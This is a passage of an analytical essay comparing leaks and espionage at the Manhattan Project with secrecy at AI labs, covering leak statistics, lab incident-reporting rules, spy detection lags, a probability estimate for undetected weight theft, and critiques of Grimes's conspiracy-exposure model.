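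The agreement also restricts what Apollo can do with an employee's warning. Apollo may publish information from the conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. All three dismissed researchers object that arrangements like these make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. An employee can now raise a concern with an outsider without leaking, but OpenAI still has considerable control over whether the public hears about it.

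## What counts of leaks can show

The Manhattan Project's official history records over 1,500 leaks. The public knows of far fewer than that from AI labs, though nobody has counted them, and this doesn't mean the labs keep secrets better.

The bomb project was much larger than any lab. If it had 125,000 people for three years, 1,500 cases come to 4 a year for every 1,000 people. A lab of 5,000 would match that rate with 60 cases in three years. The Army also looked much harder for leaks. It followed up careless remarks and counted them whether or not a newspaper printed them. If a lab employee describes a new model to a friend over dinner, probably nobody records it.

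The public learns about most lab leaks from reporters, and OpenAI gets a lot of press attention. Wartime editors mostly agreed to print nothing about atomic energy. A count based on newspapers would therefore make OpenAI look much leakier than Los Alamos, while a count based on security files might show the opposite.

### What the official figures measure

Besides the leaks, the project's history lists more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases, according to FAS. All of these are investigations, and many may have found nothing. A New York Times article reproduced in Batvinis (2014), *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reported the suspected cases as 100 "confirmed" cases of espionage and 200 acts of sabotage.

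Several cases could also come from one harmless source. In 1943 Protestant clergymen in the American South began preaching about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it posed no threat. Other cases were real, and officers took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. But during the war they did not catch Klaus Fuchs or Theodore Hall, whose leaks did far more damage.

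The period these figures cover is also uncertain. Aftergood dates the history to 1944, while the Times article describes a report from December 1945. The later date seems more likely for the finished volume because, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, Groves commissioned the history only in late 1944.

PERSEREC, the research centre that runs the US Defense Department's espionage database, counts people instead of incidents and keeps wartime cases in a separate database. It listed 117 Americans in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 209 in 2017. Some of the increase came from new spies and some from a broader definition. Herbig found that about 95 per cent of those who started before 1990 had committed classic espionage, meaning the passing of protected defence information to a foreign government, compared with only 78 per cent of those who started later. She attributes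 the change to the authorities increasingly treating other offences, such as leaks and illegal exports, as espionage.

The total can vary greatly depending on the definition. Herbig's study includes 67 Americans whose espionage began between 1990 and 2015. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 1,485 spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, but it included foreigners and people who spied on private companies, and it covered four more years.

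When a US intelligence agency believes that classified information has leaked, it can send the Justice Department a formal notice called a crimes report (The Intercept, 2021). Agencies sent 44 of these in 2009, 55 in 2013 and 18 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and 37 in 2016, according to The Washington Times (2017). They sent 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, compared with an average of 39 a year over the previous eight years (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

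Some of the jump in referrals in 2017 came from agencies becoming keener to report old leaks. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports that many of the referrals under Trump concerned leaks from months or years earlier, when Obama was president. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, spoke of a "staggering number of leaks" and said that the first six months of the Trump administration had brought as many referrals as the previous three years, which would be 96. If so, only about 24 arrived in the rest of 2017, roughly what one would expect if agencies were clearing a backlog.

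Agencies don't refer every leak, either. Herbig cites estimates of hundreds of leaks a year, several times the usual number of referrals. The public has the annual referral figures partly because Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy, kept requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover private AI labs. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) released the figures for 2017 and 2018 in response to one of his requests.

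The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees the security of companies that do classified work. In its annual reports on foreign targeting, it analyses suspicious contacts that these companies have flagged. A contact may be an odd email, a request to buy a controlled product or a job application from someone with an unusual interest in one project. A high total may mean that spies are busy or that employees are alert, and it doesn't show how many secrets anyone obtained.

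### What labs have to report

No comparable public register exists for AI labs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, mainly covers harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, not secrets that their makers have lost.

Several rules require labs to report some incidents, but each covers only part of the problem:

- California's frontier AI law, which covers a theft of weights only if someone is hurt or killed, gives large developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without naming the companies.
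- Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have five days to report a serious security breach to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to publish the report.
- Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company makes that judgement itself, and the attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.
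- American states require companies to notify people whose personal data someone has stolen. Weights and training recipes are not personal data.

If a spy on its staff stole a training recipe, a privately held lab could probably keep quiet without breaking any of these rules. OpenAI kept the 2023 breach of its internal forum from the public for more than a year. Known lab breaches therefore probably underrepresent the theft of methods relative to the theft of customer records.

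Contractors that do classified work have a broader duty to report. They must tell the government if they lose classified information, even if nobody is hurt and investors wouldn't care. Someone outside the company therefore learns of the loss, but the public doesn't necessarily learn more about contractors than about labs, because the government usually keeps these reports to itself.

### How long the atomic spies stayed hidden

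A count of spies also depends on when it is made, because detection lags behind the spying. The table shows how long four atomic spies went undetected.

| Spy | Began spying on the bomb | Officials identified him | The public learned of him | Years from start to public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | 1950 | 9 |
| Theodore Hall | 1944 | 1950 | 1995 | 51 |
| George Koval | About 1944 | Mid-1950s | 2007 | About 63 |
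| Oscar Seborer | About 1944 | About 1955 | 2019 | About 75 |

Officials needed between six and about eleven years to identify these men. Most of the remaining delay before the public learned about them came from official secrecy. Fuchs became famous because he confessed and Britain tried him in open court. Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the best evidence against him came from decoded Soviet cables, which the government did not want to reveal at a trial. Koval had left for the Soviet Union in 1948, and his work became widely known only when Vladimir Putin honoured him after his death. Historians found Seborer in FBI files that the government released decades after the investigation.

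Officials also identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, long before the famous cases became public. In *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Klehr and Haynes describe how the FBI and Army intelligence watched Arthur Adams, the Soviet officer who controlled Hiskey. Hiskey was never convicted of espionage, so any count based on convictions would miss him.

A public list of spies at Los Alamos would have had no names at the beginning of 1950, two by the end of that year (Fuchs and David Greenglass), three by the late 1990s and four after 2019, even though the number of spies had not changed since the war.

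This makes it unfair to compare the two records as they stand today. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the competition it set off was four years old by late November 2026. In the summer of 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the public did not know that any of the four men in the table was a spy.

Labs might discover thefts sooner. Computers can log who copies a file, and a spy who wants weights has to move a lot of data. Google still took about nineteen months to notice Linwei Ding's first uploads, and the CIA took about a year to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. Both lags are shorter than those for Hall and Koval, but they come only from thefts that somebody eventually discovered.

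### How much silence proves

How much the absence of any known theft of frontier weights proves depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier lab's weights, and a 30 per cent chance that the public would know by now if one had. Both figures are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds with these odds, 300 contain a theft, and the public knows about it in 90 of those. There is no public news of a theft in the other 210, or in the 700 worlds where none happened. If there has been no such news, the chance that a theft has happened is therefore 210/910, or about 23 per cent.

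If p is the original chance of a theft and d the chance that a theft would have become public, then the chance after silence is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is still 30 per cent and no theft has been reported, the probability that one occurred falls to 28 per cent if d is 10 per cent, and to 4 per cent if d is 90 per cent. The formula leaves out false reports of thefts, which would complicate the calculation without changing the conclusion.

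A reasonable value of d is close to 1 for a thief who posts the model online, but much lower for a state that wants to keep its theft secret. Of the four spies in the table, only Fuchs became publicly known within ten years. That suggests a d of 25 per cent over a decade, but four cases is a small sample, and the true share was lower if other spies were never exposed.

### Grimes's model of exposure

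Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group of people can keep a secret. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to stay silent.

His model assumes that one leak is enough to expose everything. As in the earlier calculation for the Manhattan Project, each of N people has the same independent chance p of leaking in a year, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is

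L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

This version applies when the number of people stays constant. In the original paper, Grimes also used it for groups that shrink as members die, and his curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time. That chance cannot fall, because exposure is permanent. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk in each period. The corrected formula also suits labs, which have been growing. At 4 leaks per million people per year, a lab that grew steadily from 1,000 to 5,000 employees over three years would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of exposure in that time.

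Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People Grimes assumed | Years until exposure | Minimum leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
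| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses this rate.

At that rate, the formula gives a 69 per cent chance of exposure within three years for a group of 125,000 people and about a 6 per cent chance for a lab of 5,000. The 69 per cent figure is only a rough guide to the Manhattan Project, because hundreds of thousands of people worked on it, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* With 300,000 people, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

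Grimes's formula understates the risk for large groups. It uses the chance of a leak within a year as its yearly rate, so that rate can't exceed 1. If a million people knew a secret, a leak in the first year would be nearly certain, but the formula would give only about 63 per cent. Compounding the risk over people and years, with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ, gives 78 per cent for the 125,000 people and leaves the lab's figure at 6 per cent.

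Grimes's choice of cases matters much more. If he had used the FBI's rate, the chance for a lab of 5,000 would be 88 per cent instead of 6.

### Criticism of the model

In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that three cases are too few and that the numbers of people involved are guesses. Grimes counted the NSA's whole workforce, but perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about PRISM. If 300 knew, the minimum leak rate, p, would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to keep his estimate of p low.

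Another problem could make his estimate too high. All three secrets came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones never did. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, considers this one of several serious flaws in the argument. Grimes's figure therefore isn't a safe minimum, because the headcounts lower it and the selection of exposed secrets raises it by an unknown amount.

Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years. Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became the standard treatment, reasoning that the study was not unethical before then. Hagen disagrees because the researchers had deceived the men from the start. Using 40 years lowers the rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, a small change compared with the uncertainty about how many people knew.

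His best objection is that a leak often fails to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect huge amounts of data. The press reported his claim, but little changed. Edward Snowden had much more effect seven years later because he brought documents.

The Manhattan Project supports Hagen on this point. It had 1,500 leak cases among 125,000 people over three years, which is a thousand times Grimes's rate. Yet most Americans knew nothing about the bomb until August 1945. Even the *Cleveland Press* article about Los Alamos did not reveal what the laboratory was making. Most leaks reached a few people, who either didn't understand the information or didn't pass it on.

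### Why one rate can't describe a lab

Grimes's rate of 4 leaks per million people per year is far too low for stories about AI labs. At that rate, a company with 770 employees, as OpenAI had in November 2023, would have one leak about every 325 years. OpenAI had several in the week its board dismissed Sam Altman.

A higher constant rate would not solve the problem. If a lab of 5,000 people had one press leak a month, its rate would be 2,400 leaks per million people per year. At that rate, the lab's weights would leak about 36 times in three years. No leak of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has become public, and it is hard to believe that dozens have gone unnoticed. Fewer employees can copy the weights than can repeat a sentence about a board meeting, and the penalties for copying them are much more serious.

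The leaks also weren't independent. During the board crisis, employees who read one side's story in the press had a reason to give reporters the other side's. Under a constant-rate model, leaks would be scattered randomly over the years, but these came in a burst because people were fighting over who would run the company.

A useful model would need separate leak rates for weights, methods, release plans and internal disputes, and each rate would have to rise during a crisis. To estimate these rates, researchers would need the labs' own records of incidents, including those that never reached the press, but labs don't publish these records.
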